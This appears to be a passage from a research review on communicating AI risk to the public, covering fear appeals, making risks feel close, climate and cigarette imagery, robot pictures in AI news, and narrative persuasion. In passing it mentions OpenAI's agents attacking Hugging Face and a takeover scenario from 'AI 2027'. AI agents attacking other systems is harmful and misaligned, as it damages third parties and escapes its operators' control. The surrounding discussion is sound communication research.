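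Campaigners can still give people something to do, such as signing a petition. In Tannenbaum and colleagues' review, fear appeals were most effective at encouraging one-time actions like this. Campaigners can also tell people what signatures have achieved, as long as they don't exaggerate. For extinction, an accurate message may be that one letter does little but politicians notice thousands, so readers have to believe in other people's efforts as well as their own.

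### Distress, and the experiment nobody has run

Fear distresses people even when it moves them to act. In *Parents confront a new fear*, Shammas (2026) reported for CNN on Molly Kinder, a mother of three who was walking home in Washington in September 2026 after taking her children to school. She stopped in the street when she saw AI insiders on her phone warning of human extinction. Kinder used to work at a think tank and now has her own organisation that deals with AI's effects on jobs, but she said, "I immediately reacted to it as a mother."

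One mother's story can't show how many parents feel this way, and Kinder is unusual. She knows a lot about AI policy and has more ways to influence it than almost any other parent. If the warnings distressed her, they could be harder on someone who has no idea what to do next. Some distress is a reasonable response to a real danger, and many parents would rather know about it. But if the model is right, frightened people who see no remedy are distressed without benefiting from the warning.

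Researchers have mostly treated fear as a sign that their message worked as designed, not as a harm. Only 71 of the 248 samples in Tannenbaum and colleagues' review measured how afraid people felt. In those 71, the frightening messages raised fear by *d* = 1.00 and moved people towards the recommended action by *d* = 0.30. About 84 in 100 people who received them were more afraid than the average person in the comparison group, and about 62 in 100 were closer than that average person to doing what the message asked. The added fear may be worthwhile if the message gets someone to a cancer screening, but less so if all they can do is worry.

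None of these studies tested a warning about AI in all four cells of the model. To do that, researchers could write a plain account and a frightening account of the same AI catastrophe, with the same facts. Half the readers of each account would also read an honest passage on which rules might prevent the catastrophe and how public pressure could help bring them about. The researchers would then count how many people actually write to their representative. A week later, they would ask everyone how distressed they are and how the catastrophe would happen. They should also record who stops reading, since people who turn away from a message rarely finish the survey.

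If the frightening account has an effect size of 0.31 with the efficacy passage and no effect without it, as in the six health studies, the experiment would need about 330 people in each of its four groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. It would need more if few people write letters, or if researchers want to test separately the claim that rules would work and the claim that the reader can help bring them about.

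If the frightening account produced more letters only among people who had read the efficacy passage, campaigners would have good reason to always publish the two together. If it produced more letters in both groups, they would have to decide whether the extra letters were worth the extra distress. If it produced more distress and no more letters in either group, they could present the same facts calmly.

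## Whether making a risk feel close changes what people support

Guides to climate communication often recommend making the danger feel closer. The Australian Psychological Society, for example, suggests telling people how many more days of extreme heat their own town now gets. Some AI campaigners similarly prefer to talk about jobs and children rather than extinction, arguing that people struggle to engage with dangers unconnected to their own lives.

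### Construal level theory

The usual justification is construal level theory, which grew out of work by the psychologists Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope in the 1990s. According to the theory, people think abstractly about things that are distant in time, place, social closeness or likelihood, and concretely about things that are near. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a friend's wedding. A year ahead, you think about love and well-dressed guests, but by the day before you are thinking about what to wear and how to get from the hotel to the ceremony.

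Communicators reason that people think vaguely about a danger that feels remote and put off acting on it, so a message that makes it feel closer should win support for action. That will work only if the message does make the danger feel closer, and if people who feel closer to a danger support action more. Researchers have to test these two assumptions separately, because a message could convince people that a flood might reach their street without changing their minds about a carbon tax.

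Construal level theory predicts that distance changes how people decide, not how willing they are to act, as Brügger, Morton and Dessai (2016) point out in *“Proximising” climate change reconsidered*. So the theory doesn't imply that making a risk feel closer increases support. In the paper's two experiments, participants who focused on distant effects of climate change relied more on their scepticism when making judgements about it, and those who focused on nearby effects relied more on their fear. Bringing climate change nearer might therefore move someone who is already frightened and have little effect on someone who isn't.

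### The theory in 78 laboratories

Even the basic claim about abstract and concrete thinking is now in doubt. Calderon and colleagues tested it in 78 laboratories with 11,775 participants from 27 countries and regions. Each participant imagined everyday activities in either a near or a distant setting and chose between two descriptions of each activity. For locking a door, the choices were "putting a key in the lock" (concrete) and "securing the house" (abstract). A positive effect in the table means that people chose more abstract descriptions for the distant setting, as the theory predicts.

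| Kind of distance | Near and distant settings | Earlier experiment | Result in 78 laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Tomorrow, or next year | 0.92 (32 people) | 0.08 |
| Place | A new home near your own city, or near a faraway one | 0.55 (68 people) | 0.04 |
| Social closeness | Someone like you, or someone very different | No direct equivalent | −0.27 |
| Likelihood | A friend's move that is 95 percent likely, or 5 percent likely | No direct equivalent | 0.03 |

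Only time had a statistically significant effect in the predicted direction, and it was a third of one extra abstract choice out of 19. A study would need about 4,900 people to detect an effect that small reliably, but the typical earlier study had 70. The effect of social closeness was the opposite of the one predicted because the abstract descriptions also sound nicer, and people chose nicer descriptions for someone like themselves. When Calderon and colleagues adjusted for this, the effect disappeared.

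Defenders of the theory reply in *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal* that many participants weren't paying attention, some translations were poor and some settings were confusing. They also ran a new study and found an effect of time. Inattention and poor translation don't explain much. About 17 percent of participants failed a question about what they had just imagined, but leaving them out barely changed the estimates, and the results didn't vary noticeably by country or language. A fairer complaint is that Calderon and colleagues used one questionnaire throughout, which captures only part of what the theory means by abstract thinking. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, by another group of commentators, also raises questions about measurement.

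A separate project, *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), repeated 20 randomly chosen published studies of the theory with two and a half times as many participants, and 19 failed to replicate. The choice of questionnaire can't explain those failures.

Calderon and colleagues didn't test whether making a risk feel close changes what people support, so the advice to communicators could still be right. But it now needs its own evidence, because the theory gives much less reason to believe it.

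### Climate change already feels close

The advice also assumes that people feel far from the danger to begin with. But in *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated*, van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023) reviewed 27 opinion polls and concluded that most people see climate change as happening now and nearby. In one 1997 poll, almost half of Americans thought it had already started.

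How close people say climate change feels depends on the question. *Do we really think climate change is a distant threat?* (Reynolds, 2024) lists some of the polls in the review. In one, 82 percent of Europeans, 76 percent of Americans and 98 percent of Chinese respondents reported that climate change affected their everyday lives. In a British poll, only 21 percent thought it had already affected them significantly. Both results can be true, since a hotter summer can affect people's lives without affecting them significantly.

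Van Valkengoed and colleagues then looked at whether people who feel closer to climate change do more about it. Some studies found that they do, others found no relationship, and a few found the opposite. For example, some people who expected serious consequences for society but few for themselves strongly supported climate policies, particularly if they thought developing countries would suffer. Concern for strangers can lead people to support a policy, and a message focused on the reader's own town doesn't appeal to that concern.

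Correlations can't show which way the influence runs, so the 30 experiments in the review matter more. Van Valkengoed and colleagues found little evidence in those experiments that presenting climate change as closer increases action. For instance, participants had similar intentions whether they watched videos about local or distant effects. *Whose house is on fire; when will we fail?* found that messages presenting climate change as closer in time, or as affecting people like the reader, don't reliably change how distant it feels. In the 63-country experiment on climate messages, the exercise for reducing distance did raise belief, but only slightly.

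Ben Newell, a psychologist at the University of New South Wales, admits in UNSW's *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'* (2023) that he has often used psychological distance in his talks because it starts a conversation. He now thinks communicators have confused a good talking point with a scientific explanation. Telling people that everyone else sees climate change as remote might discourage them from acting. Van Valkengoed similarly suggested to the climate magazine Grist that the myth that most people see climate change as remote could help explain why people underestimate how much others care.

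### Writing a story about your own life

Most communicators can't write a different message for every reader. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a program meant to address this by helping people write about their own lives as if a disaster had happened. Participants fill in a form about their circumstances, which the program uses to write the start of a story. They then continue the story, and whenever they pause, a language model suggests the next few words, which they can accept or ignore.

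The researchers ran two experiments. One was about science funding and had 1,007 participants. A third of them spent six minutes writing about a medical appointment that was 14 months away because the government had cut grants for training specialists. Another third read an expert-written story about a girl whose cancer doctors cured with a new treatment. The rest used the program to write about something unrelated, either meeting a celebrity or hearing sounds turn into colours. The other experiment, with 894 participants, had the same structure but was about a cyberattack on satellites, and its expert-written story came from a NATO workshop.

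Afterwards everyone answered questions about how close the issue felt and what they thought of the policy. The numbers below are differences measured in standard deviations, so they can be read like *d*.

| Effect of writing your own story | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| Felt closeness, compared with the expert-written story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Felt closeness, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
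| Policy attitudes, compared with the expert-written story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (could be chance) | 0.67 |

Subtracting within the table also shows that, compared with unrelated writing, the expert-written stories made science funding feel closer by 0.44 and satellite security by 0.52. They changed policy attitudes by −0.06 and 0.13, respectively, differences small enough to be chance. So two stories of the kind a campaign might publish made their issues feel much closer but had little or no effect on what people supported.

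The gains in closeness are a little less impressive than they look. In the science experiment, one of the two questions was whether participants could clearly imagine how funding cuts might affect them personally. Anyone who had just spent six minutes writing about those effects would find it hard to say no.

Ashkinaze and colleagues think policy attitudes changed more for satellites because people had fewer settled opinions about them. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage in the previous two years, and political ideology explained more of people's views on it. Compared with the expert-written story, the program also changed attitudes to science funding by 0.32 among people who knew little about the subject, and by almost nothing among the rest. This explanation is plausible, but the two experiments also measured attitudes differently. The science funding experiment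 used two questions, one of which was hardly about policy because it asked how much American science had benefited the participant. The satellite experiment used seven, covering spending and willingness to vote against cuts.

Statistically, how close people felt to the risk accounted for more than half of the program's advantage over the expert-written stories in policy attitudes. But the researchers couldn't randomly assign people to feel close, and they asked about closeness and policy in the same sitting. Participants who already favoured spending on satellite security may have been more willing to say that the issue mattered to their lives.

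Participants' comments show two problems that writers of AI scenarios also face. The details that made the stories vivid made some people doubt them. The 14-month wait was the second most common reason people gave both for the science story working and for it failing. One participant found the satellite story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Others became so absorbed in their own predicament that they lost sight of the policy. This problem accounted for about one in eight substantive complaints about the science story and one in six about the satellite story. The latter included complaints that the story didn't explain how better security could have prevented the attack.

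The program would work just as well on an invented danger, and Ashkinaze and colleagues warn that someone could use it to make such dangers feel personal. But they think people are harder to manipulate when they do some of the writing themselves.

### Letters from 2050

Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) tried a different kind of personal message in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, and it changed neither felt closeness nor support. The 1,654 American parents in the study read about two versions of 2050, one in which the world had acted on climate change and one in which it hadn't. Some read a neutral policy report. Others read the same content as AI-written letters in the voice of a stranger living in 2050. A third group read letters in the voice of their own child, which the AI had tailored using the child's name, age and location.

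Parents who read either kind of letter felt more empathy for people living in 2050, by about half a point or slightly more. But they supported climate policies no more than parents who read the report, and the researchers could rule out a gain of more than about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. Each parent also received a 50-cent bonus that they could donate to a reforestation charity. Parents who had read letters were three or four percentage points more likely to donate, a difference that could easily be chance. A letter from their own child worked no better than one from a stranger.

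The letters did not make climate change feel closer to parents, as measured by two questions about whether it would mostly affect people they didn't know and whether its effects were uncertain. So the experiment can't show whether feeling closer would have increased support, but it does show that parents can feel for people in the future without changing their minds about policy.

The letters also made the better future seem less likely, by 0.42 points on a seven-point scale when a stranger wrote and 0.30 when the child did. Parents who thought that future was more likely tended to support climate policy more, so the drop may have offset some of the benefit of empathy. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis.

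Another problem with the comparison is that the researchers counted only parents who had opened both futures, which left 659 in the report group and 480 in the group that read letters from their imaginary child. If more people gave up on the letters, the parents who remained may have differed from those who read the report. Parents who persisted with the letters were probably more interested in the subject than average, which makes it more striking that the letters didn't increase support.

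### How far away AI risk feels

There is much less evidence about AI. For *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza asked 1,026 Swedes between June and October 2024 whether AI would cause various changes and, if so, when.

| Expected result of AI | Within 10 years | Later | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 57.3% | 25.3% | 17.4% |
| Major increase in unemployment | 27.8% | 13.1% | 59.1% |
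| Major deterioration of democracy | 27.8% | 10.9% | 61.3% |
| Machines that do all jobs as well as people | 13.1% | 15.2% | 71.6% |
| Superintelligence beyond human control | 9.5% | 24.5% | 66.1% |

Most of these Swedes saw an AI takeover as distant mainly because they thought it was unlikely. Two thirds thought that uncontrollable superintelligence would never happen, so telling them it could arrive in 2030 instead of 2050 would be no use unless they first had a reason to believe it could happen at all. Unemployment felt closer, but most people didn't expect that either, and only medical breakthroughs felt close to a majority.

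These answers were probably not very firm, because more Swedes expected superintelligence beyond human control than expected machines that could do every job as well as people, though a superintelligence ought to be able to do those jobs too. Only a quarter of the people invited took part. All of them answered before the events of 2026, so a survey today might give quite different results.

Americans have given much earlier dates. In a 2023 survey reported in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), the median guess for the first superintelligence was five years away, excluding people who thought it would never come. That is about 2028, as early as in *AI 2027*. But the answers depended heavily on wording. People expected "human-level AI" in five years and "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) in only two, although the terms mean nearly the same thing.

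How close a danger feels depends on how much it seems to concern you, as well as on when it might happen. Kirkpatrick's 2022 doctoral dissertation, *Communicating Proximity*, showed Americans media reports on AI's threat to the economy and directly measured how close the threat felt. Reports that described the general pattern made the threat feel closer than reports about individual cases, and people were more willing to share them. Construal level theory would predict the opposite, because an individual case is more concrete. The result also complicates the advice to tell one victim's story, since readers can easily decide that what happened to a stranger won't happen to them, while a trend might include them.

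### Closeness and dates

A writer who sets an AI catastrophe in the reader's own street adds no factual claim, because human extinction caused by AI would reach every street. But making the catastrophe feel soon or likely is a forecast, and experts disagree enormously. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99 percent, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field, puts it at effectively zero.

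Experts' forecasts are no more settled. Fors Connolly and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, whose combined forecast gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but an even chance of automating every occupation only by 2116. Anyone can therefore make the risk feel near or remote by choosing which date to quote. AI has advanced very quickly since 2023, so 2116 now looks much too late, but it is still unclear which earlier date a campaigner should use.

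Making a story personal may unavoidably affect what readers think will happen. The parents who read letters learned about the same two futures as those who read the policy report, but they thought the good one was less likely. A story in which the reader's own family dies in an AI catastrophe could similarly make the catastrophe seem more likely, even if the writer says clearly that nobody knows whether it will happen.

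Making AI risk feel closer could improve some readers' understanding. Someone who is certain that uncontrollable AI will never exist is more confident than most experts, and a story might make them reconsider. But an American who already expects superintelligence in five years doesn't need to hear an earlier date. The same story could therefore make one person's beliefs more accurate and another's less accurate, and an average increase in how close the risk feels wouldn't show which had happened more often.

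A near date could also reduce support for rules. Laws usually take years to pass, so someone convinced that superintelligence is two years away may decide it's too late to regulate, or that their own country should build it first. Real incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face, avoid some of these difficulties because they don't depend on a forecast.

### An experiment that would settle it

Ashkinaze and colleagues have released their program for other researchers to use, and a new scenario needs only a short configuration file. Running it with a story about losing control of AI would show whether opinions about AI respond more like those about satellite security or those about science funding. Satellite security may be the better comparison for people who have hardly thought about AI, but there are fewer such people now that AI is so often in the news.

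To find out why a message works, though, the researchers would have to vary closeness and dates separately. They could set the same account of an AI catastrophe either in the reader's own town and workplace or somewhere far away. Each version would give no date, a single early year or the full range of expert forecasts. Afterwards they would ask readers how close the danger felt, how likely they thought it was, when they expected it and which policies they supported. They should also ask where AI ranks among readers' priorities, because many voters already support safety rules without caring much about them. They would repeat the questions a few weeks later, because Ashkinaze and colleagues measured everything right after the writing.

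The study would need about 600 people in each group to reliably detect a gain in support of 0.16, and nearly 1,600 to detect a gain of 0.10. Ashkinaze and colleagues planned for about 300 in each group, enough to reliably detect a difference of 0.23.

If the local version increased support without changing people's forecasts, campaigners could make AI risk feel close without misleading anyone about dates. If support rose only among people who had read a single early year, campaigners would be persuading them with a forecast that might be wrong. If people felt closer to the danger but supported the same policies as before, as they did after reading the expert-written stories, campaigners would do better to use the space to explain what a good rule would do.

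## What iconic images do to attention and understanding

The polar bear has been the best-known image of climate change for decades. Communicators who want the problem to feel closer often blame the image for making it seem distant, since polar bears live far from almost everyone who sees it. The stock picture in news stories about AI is a humanoid robot, which looks nothing like the systems most people use. Researchers have studied polar bear images far more than robot images, so most of the evidence on pictures comes from research on climate change and cigarette packets.

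### How a picture comes to stand for an issue

*Engaging with Climate Change Imagery* (O'Neill, 2017), a review of the research, describes three ways pictures differ from words. A picture resembles the thing it shows, whereas the word "sun" looks nothing like the sun. Viewers tend to treat a photograph as a direct record of reality and forget that somebody chose the subject and the angle. And a picture can't state that one thing causes another. To show without words that climate scientists predict more extreme heat, you might combine a scientist, a rising graph and a blazing sun, but O'Neill points out that someone could take this to mean that scientists are trying to change the sun's output.

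Viewers interpret a picture using what they already believe. In the 1972 Apollo 17 photograph of the whole Earth, some people see a fragile home that humans must protect, while others see proof that humans have mastered the planet. A picture becomes an icon when enough people interpret it the same way that it needs no caption.

Corner, Webster and colleagues say in *Seven principles for visual climate change communication* that activists chose the polar bear as a symbol in the 1980s. O'Neill instead credits ecologists, who drew attention to the bears' prospects in the early 1990s. Either way, the bear began as an early warning. Campaigners then took it up, and it became common on climate marches. By 2017 it was so familiar that a British newspaper's April Fool's joke was about polar bears fleeing to Scotland.

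The polar bear image brings to mind melting ice and an innocent victim, and the science behind it is sound. If sea ice shrinks as projected, the bears will largely disappear from the southern parts of their range by the middle of the century. But the image leaves out the power stations and cars that cause the melting, the people harmed by heat and floods, and anything a viewer could do about it.

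Polar bear pictures have also embarrassed the scientists they were meant to help. In 2010 *Science* published a letter in which climate scientists defended the integrity of their field, and the editors illustrated it with a photoshopped picture of a polar bear. They replaced the picture after a row. The fake was especially useful to critics because the letter was about honesty.

### Important, or something you can act on

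In 2009, O'Neill and the geographer Mike Hulme tested six icons in British workshops. Experts had picked the West Antarctic Ice Sheet, the circulation of the Atlantic and the growing acidity of the oceans, while members of the public had picked polar bears, London and the Norfolk Broads (wetlands in eastern England). Participants generally engaged more with the public's choices, which they could picture and care about. They judged the polar bear the least relevant of the six. Many still felt a strong emotional connection to it, but others found it such a cliché that they lost interest.

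For *On the use of imagery for climate change engagement* (2013), O'Neill, Boykoff and colleagues held workshops in Melbourne, Norwich and Boulder, Colorado. Participants sorted newspaper pictures by how much each made them feel that climate change was important, and again by how much each made them feel they could do something about it.

| Picture | Climate change felt important | People felt able to act |
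|---|---|---|
| Floods, melting ice, cracked ground | Yes | No, the reverse |
| Polar bear | Yes, fairly | No |
| Graph of rising temperatures | Yes, somewhat | No effect |
| Solar panels, wind farm, electric car | Little effect | Yes |
| Politicians | No, strongly the reverse | The reverse, among Australians |

O'Neill and colleagues concluded that few pictures, if any, do both. Another team got largely the same results in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. *Getting the picture* (O'Neill, 2025), a masterclass on climate images, still included these findings more than a decade later.

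The results are weaker evidence than they seem for the claim that a picture of a flood makes people feel helpless. Participants in this kind of study usually have to spread the pictures along a fixed scale, so some must end up near the bottom. A flood may rank below a solar panel because the solar panel suggests something to do, even if seeing the flood made no one less confident. To find out whether the flood picture lowers confidence, researchers have to compare people who saw it with people who didn't.

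In 2016, Sol Hart and Lauren Feldman showed a large panel of Americans invented news stories about climate change with different pictures. Pictures of a flood and of smokestacks changed neither how important people thought the issue was nor how able they felt to act. A picture of solar panels did make people feel more able to act when the text also discussed actions. Chapman (2018), in *Three Investigations into the Dynamics and Implications of Identity-Protective Cognition*, describes an Australian study in which dramatic pictures of climate damage made people feel alarmed, angry or afraid without making them less willing to respond. So O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole's earlier worry that frightening pictures distance people from the problem remains plausible but unproven.

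The finding about politicians is the most awkward one for AI. The pictures that made people feel able to act on climate change showed things a household or a town could install, and nothing similar would protect anyone from an out-of-control AI. The remedies are laws and treaties, so the obvious picture of a solution is a politician, and pictures of politicians did worst in the sorting studies. Pictures of celebrities and business leaders also did badly on both measures, and many stories about AI show a chief executive.

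### Which pictures people believe

In 2015, Corner and colleagues, working for the charity Climate Outreach, held four discussion groups in London and Berlin with 32 people in all. They then showed six pictures each to 3,014 survey participants in Britain, Germany and the United States.

The discussion groups disliked anything that looked staged. A photograph of children celebrating their school's new solar panels produced the most positive feelings of any picture in the survey, but the groups called it "gimmicky". They laughed at a picture of a family who looked delighted watching a man install draught excluders, and preferred one of a man unrolling roof insulation, because he seemed to be doing real work. They also responded strongly to a picture of a Nigerian man looking straight at the camera with a fire behind him. Few understood what was happening, but many wanted to know.

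Politicians also did badly, though how they appeared made some difference. In the survey, pictures of Barack Obama and David Cameron ranked last for making people want to change their own behaviour. A photograph of Angela Merkel looking out of an aircraft window at wind turbines did slightly better, and some people in the groups liked fairly dull pictures of negotiators at a climate summit. A campaign for AI regulation might therefore do better to show an inspector working at a desk than a minister giving a speech.

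Survey respondents felt they understood the polar bear picture best, but it annoyed people in the discussion groups, and one participant compared it to a bad advertisement. Corner and colleagues suggest that classic pictures work when people react quickly but lose their appeal when people think about them. The order of the discussion may also have mattered. Chapman, who worked on the project, explains that every group saw the clichéd pictures first, as a set. A polar bear may look more clichéd next to a burning globe than it does alone beside a news story.

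The survey also can't show that the polar bear helps people understand climate change, because it asked only how well they felt they understood what the picture was meant to convey. Someone who sees a bear on a small piece of ice and thinks "global warming" has understood the picture, even if they wrongly believe that the hole in the ozone layer causes the warming. People are also poor judges of their own understanding. Another team showed climate graphs to British and German planners and found no consistent link between how well the planners thought they understood a graph and how well they actually did.

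### What's wrong with the polar bear

Corner and colleagues object that the bear has reinforced the impression of climate change as a distant problem, but the evidence for this is thin. Van Valkengoed and colleagues reviewed opinion polls and found that most people already see climate change as happening here and now. The bear may have slowed the spread of that view over the decades it has been in use, but it didn't prevent it.

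Pictures of damage close to home also have drawbacks. When the discussion groups saw a picture of a flooded British town, some people found it more worrying because it was local. Others assumed the residents would be fine once the insurance paid out, and felt more for people in poorer countries. One participant thought it selfish for Westerners to care more about Western victims.

A better objection is that the polar bear image makes people think about bears instead of global warming. One participant said, "I might donate for the polar bear thingy, but not for global warming." This person paid attention, felt concern and thought of a way to help, but with a much smaller problem. A picture of one victim of an AI system could have the same effect if viewers want to help the victim but never think about the system.

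### Pictures on cigarette packets

The strongest evidence for graphic pictures comes from cigarette packets. By 2015, 77 countries and territories required pictorial warnings. *Pictorial cigarette pack warnings* (Noar, Hall and colleagues, 2015) pooled 37 experiments, with 33,613 participants, that compared pictorial with text-only warnings. A positive number in the table means that the outcome was greater among people who saw pictures.

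| Outcome | Effect of pictures (*d*) | People tested |
|---|---|---|
| The warning grabbed their attention | 0.79 | 18,379 |
| Fear, disgust or other bad feelings | 0.54 | 16,906 |
| Irritation at the warning | 0.50 | 14,324 |
| Intention to quit | 0.54 | 16,671 |
| Remembering the text of the warning | −0.03 | 15,052 |
| Judged likelihood of harm from smoking | 0.02 | 14,460 |
| Confidence that they could quit | 0.01 | 3,385 |

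About 79 in 100 people who saw a warning with a picture found it more eye-catching than the average person who saw only text did. The pictures also made people more determined to quit. But people didn't remember the words any better or think disease was more likely, and the studies were large enough to rule out all but a tiny effect on either.

These experiments were quite artificial. Most showed each warning once, often on a screen, and all but one questioned people immediately afterwards. In 16 of the 37, the pictorial warnings also used different words from the plain ones, so the words may explain part of the difference.

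The results also depended heavily on how researchers made the comparison. When the same people saw both kinds of warning, they rated the pictures much more likely to put people off smoking (*d* = 1.37). When separate groups each saw one kind, the gap was far smaller (*d* = 0.51). Smokers don't see the two side by side in a shop, so the smaller number is more realistic. Campaigners who test AI posters by asking people to pick the strongest from a set can expect the same exaggeration.

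Brewer, Hall and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings on Changes in Smoking Behavior*, ran a more realistic test. For four weeks, smokers in California and North Carolina had pictorial or text-only warnings on their own packs. Smokers with pictorial warnings were more likely to try to quit during the trial. They also skipped more cigarettes, thought more about the harms and talked more about quitting.

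Noar and colleagues had wondered whether a single look at graphic warnings was too little to change people's beliefs about the risk. But Brewer's team reported in 2019 that four weeks of exposure to the pictures had changed almost none of the beliefs and attitudes they measured among 2,149 smokers, according to the systematic review *The effectiveness of graphic health warnings on tobacco products*.

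Pictures don't always change behaviour. In *Effect of Graphic Warning Labels on Cigarette Packs on US Smokers' Cognitions* (2021), Strong, Pierce and colleagues spent three months following daily smokers who weren't ready to quit. Graphic warnings made them think more about quitting and like their brand's packets less, but didn't clearly make them more worried about their health. They smoked as much as before. The pictures may mainly help people who are already inclined to stop.

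So a picture can change what people try to do without teaching them anything. Nearly every smoker already knows that smoking kills, but the warning on the packet reminds them when they are about to smoke and the sensible action is obvious. Someone who smokes a packet a day and looks at the warning 20 times a day could be reminded up to 7,300 times a year.

A picture about AI catastrophe has none of these advantages. Many viewers doubt that the harm is possible, and they see the picture only now and then and have no immediate way to act on it. The comparison works better for some present harms. A bank could warn customers about scammers who clone relatives' voices whenever they are about to send money to someone new. Such scams already happen, the warning would appear at the right moment, and the customer could hang up and call the relative back. The cigarette research gives no reason to expect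 that a shocking picture would persuade someone who doesn't already believe in the danger of extinction.

### Robots, brains and the Terminator

News images of AI tend to show a white humanoid robot, a glowing blue brain, streams of falling code, or a metal finger reaching for a human one in imitation of Michelangelo's *Creation of Adam*. Stories about existential risk have often included a picture of the Terminator's chrome skull.

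Better Images of AI, a nonprofit project that offers journalists free alternatives to such pictures, argues that they hide the people who build and use AI, and so hide who is responsible for it. It also says they raise false expectations, feed misplaced fears and draw attention away from what AI already does. Its library includes pictures of data, workers and everyday uses.

The Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal made a different objection in their 2020 paper *The Whiteness of AI*. They noted that robots in films and stock photographs, and the voices of many virtual assistants, nearly all seem white. They argued that this is because Western culture associates whiteness with intelligence, professional work and power, and that these images leave people of colour out of the imagined future. On this view, images of robots mislead people about who AI is for as well as what it is.

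The first objection fits what O'Neill says about pictures in general. The danger of AI lies mostly in causes, such as why a system might pursue something its makers didn't intend and why nobody would stop it in time. A picture of a robot can't show these causes, so viewers supply their own, and the Terminator leads them to assume hatred. The Terminator also has a body, although an AI could do enormous damage without one.

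But a picture of a robot, like one of a polar bear, shows readers at a glance what an article is about, and a picture of grey cabinets in a data centre doesn't. Editors may keep using robots for that reason, however bad the other effects. Cave and Dihal and Better Images of AI also base their case mainly on analysis of the pictures themselves, which can show what a picture contains but not what readers take from it. Many readers may treat the robot as decoration and learn only from the words.

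No experiment seems to have given people the same article about AI with different pictures and measured what they believed afterwards. Such an experiment would be easy to run. One group would see a humanoid robot, another a chief executive, another engineers at work in a data centre and another no picture. Everyone would then explain in their own words how AI could cause a catastrophe and who could prevent it. If Better Images of AI is right, those who saw the robot should mention machines turning evil more often and companies less often. If the picture only signals the topic, the groups should give similar answers, and campaigners would not need to worry about robot pictures. The experiment should also measure how seriously people took the article, because a robot picture might make a careful argument look like science fiction.

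### A catastrophe nobody can photograph

Campaigners against nuclear weapons had pictures of the mushroom cloud and the ruins of Hiroshima, and climate campaigners have pictures of real floods. AI risk has no such image, most obviously because no AI catastrophe has happened. If one caused human extinction, nobody would be left to see pictures of it, and even a catastrophe in progress might be hard to photograph. During the takeover in *AI 2027*, for example, photographs would show busy factories and pleased officials.

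Research on climate images suggests that campaigners would be mistaken to use AI to make invented pictures look like photographs. People in the discussion groups resented even genuine photographs that looked posed, and the altered polar bear in *Science* shows the risk of illustrating a factual warning with a fake picture. Readers would at least not mistake an obvious drawing or diagram for a record of a real event.

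Real pictures of recent incidents are mostly less dramatic. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, software sent commands to other software, so a photograph of the servers would have looked the same as on any other day. The accurate pictures of that attack are the records of what the agents typed, which need explaining, and the faces of the people who had to deal with it. Corner and colleagues' results suggest the faces would work better, because people respond most to one or two individuals who show real emotion and look at the camera.

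Angela Lipps's arrest would make a more instructive picture, because by her account she looked quite unlike the woman in the bank's footage. If a newspaper printed photos of the two women side by side, readers could make the comparison she says the police failed to make. They could see that the software had made a mistake and that a person could have caught it. They would still need a caption to learn how the software picked her out.

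Aid charities' photographs of suffering people have attracted similar criticism. Corner and colleagues pass on advice from research on those charities to include the person's own words, so that viewers see someone with a point of view and not just a victim. Lipps can give her own account, but Adam Raine, the teenager whose parents blame ChatGPT for his death, can't, so a campaign that used his photograph would depend on his parents to decide what it should stand for.

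## Whether stories leave people with more accurate beliefs

People who write scenarios about AI hope to help readers understand the danger better. Few researchers have tested whether the scenarios do this, because most have measured concern instead.

### Absorbed readers argue less

People tend to think of objections when they read an argument. If an essay warns that humans could lose control of AI, a reader may think, "Why not just switch it off?" Psychologists call this counter-arguing, and it is one of the main ways people resist persuasion. In *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, Oschatz and Marker (2020) explain that readers absorbed in a story are thinking about the plot and characters, so they may not notice that somebody is trying to persuade them, and they come up with fewer objections. The difference seems modest. Chelsea Ratcliff and Ye Sun pooled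 earlier experiments in 2020 and found a correlation of −0.13 between reading a story and counter-arguing, equivalent to a *d* of about −0.26.

People absorbed in a thriller may never ask, "Why not just switch it off?" That is a good question, and anyone who understands the case for worrying about AI should be able to say how its proponents answer it. Absorption also lowers people's resistance to false claims as much as to true ones.

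*The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) pooled 77 experiments on films, television and radio dramas, with 24,380 participants. The stories moved people's beliefs towards their message by 0.32 standard deviations, compared with seeing nothing or something unrelated. The effects were about as large after a delay, but smaller in everyday settings than in laboratories or online. The experiments measured agreement with the message whether or not it was true, so the result doesn't show whether people's beliefs became more accurate.

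Stories also had little advantage over other ways of presenting the same content. Rahmani and colleagues found no statistically significant difference on any outcome in the 14 such comparisons, though there were too few studies to rule out a small one. Oschatz and Marker pooled a different set of 14 studies and found that stories changed attitudes and intentions more than non-narrative messages did, but not beliefs. If that holds for AI, a scenario will teach people no more than a clear essay would, provided they read the essay. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that the main advantage of stories may be that more people are willing to sit through them.

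### What people remember a day later

Beliefs also depend on what people remember. In *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2024) report that the effect of a statistic on people's beliefs faded by 73 percent within a day, while the effect of a story faded by 32 percent.

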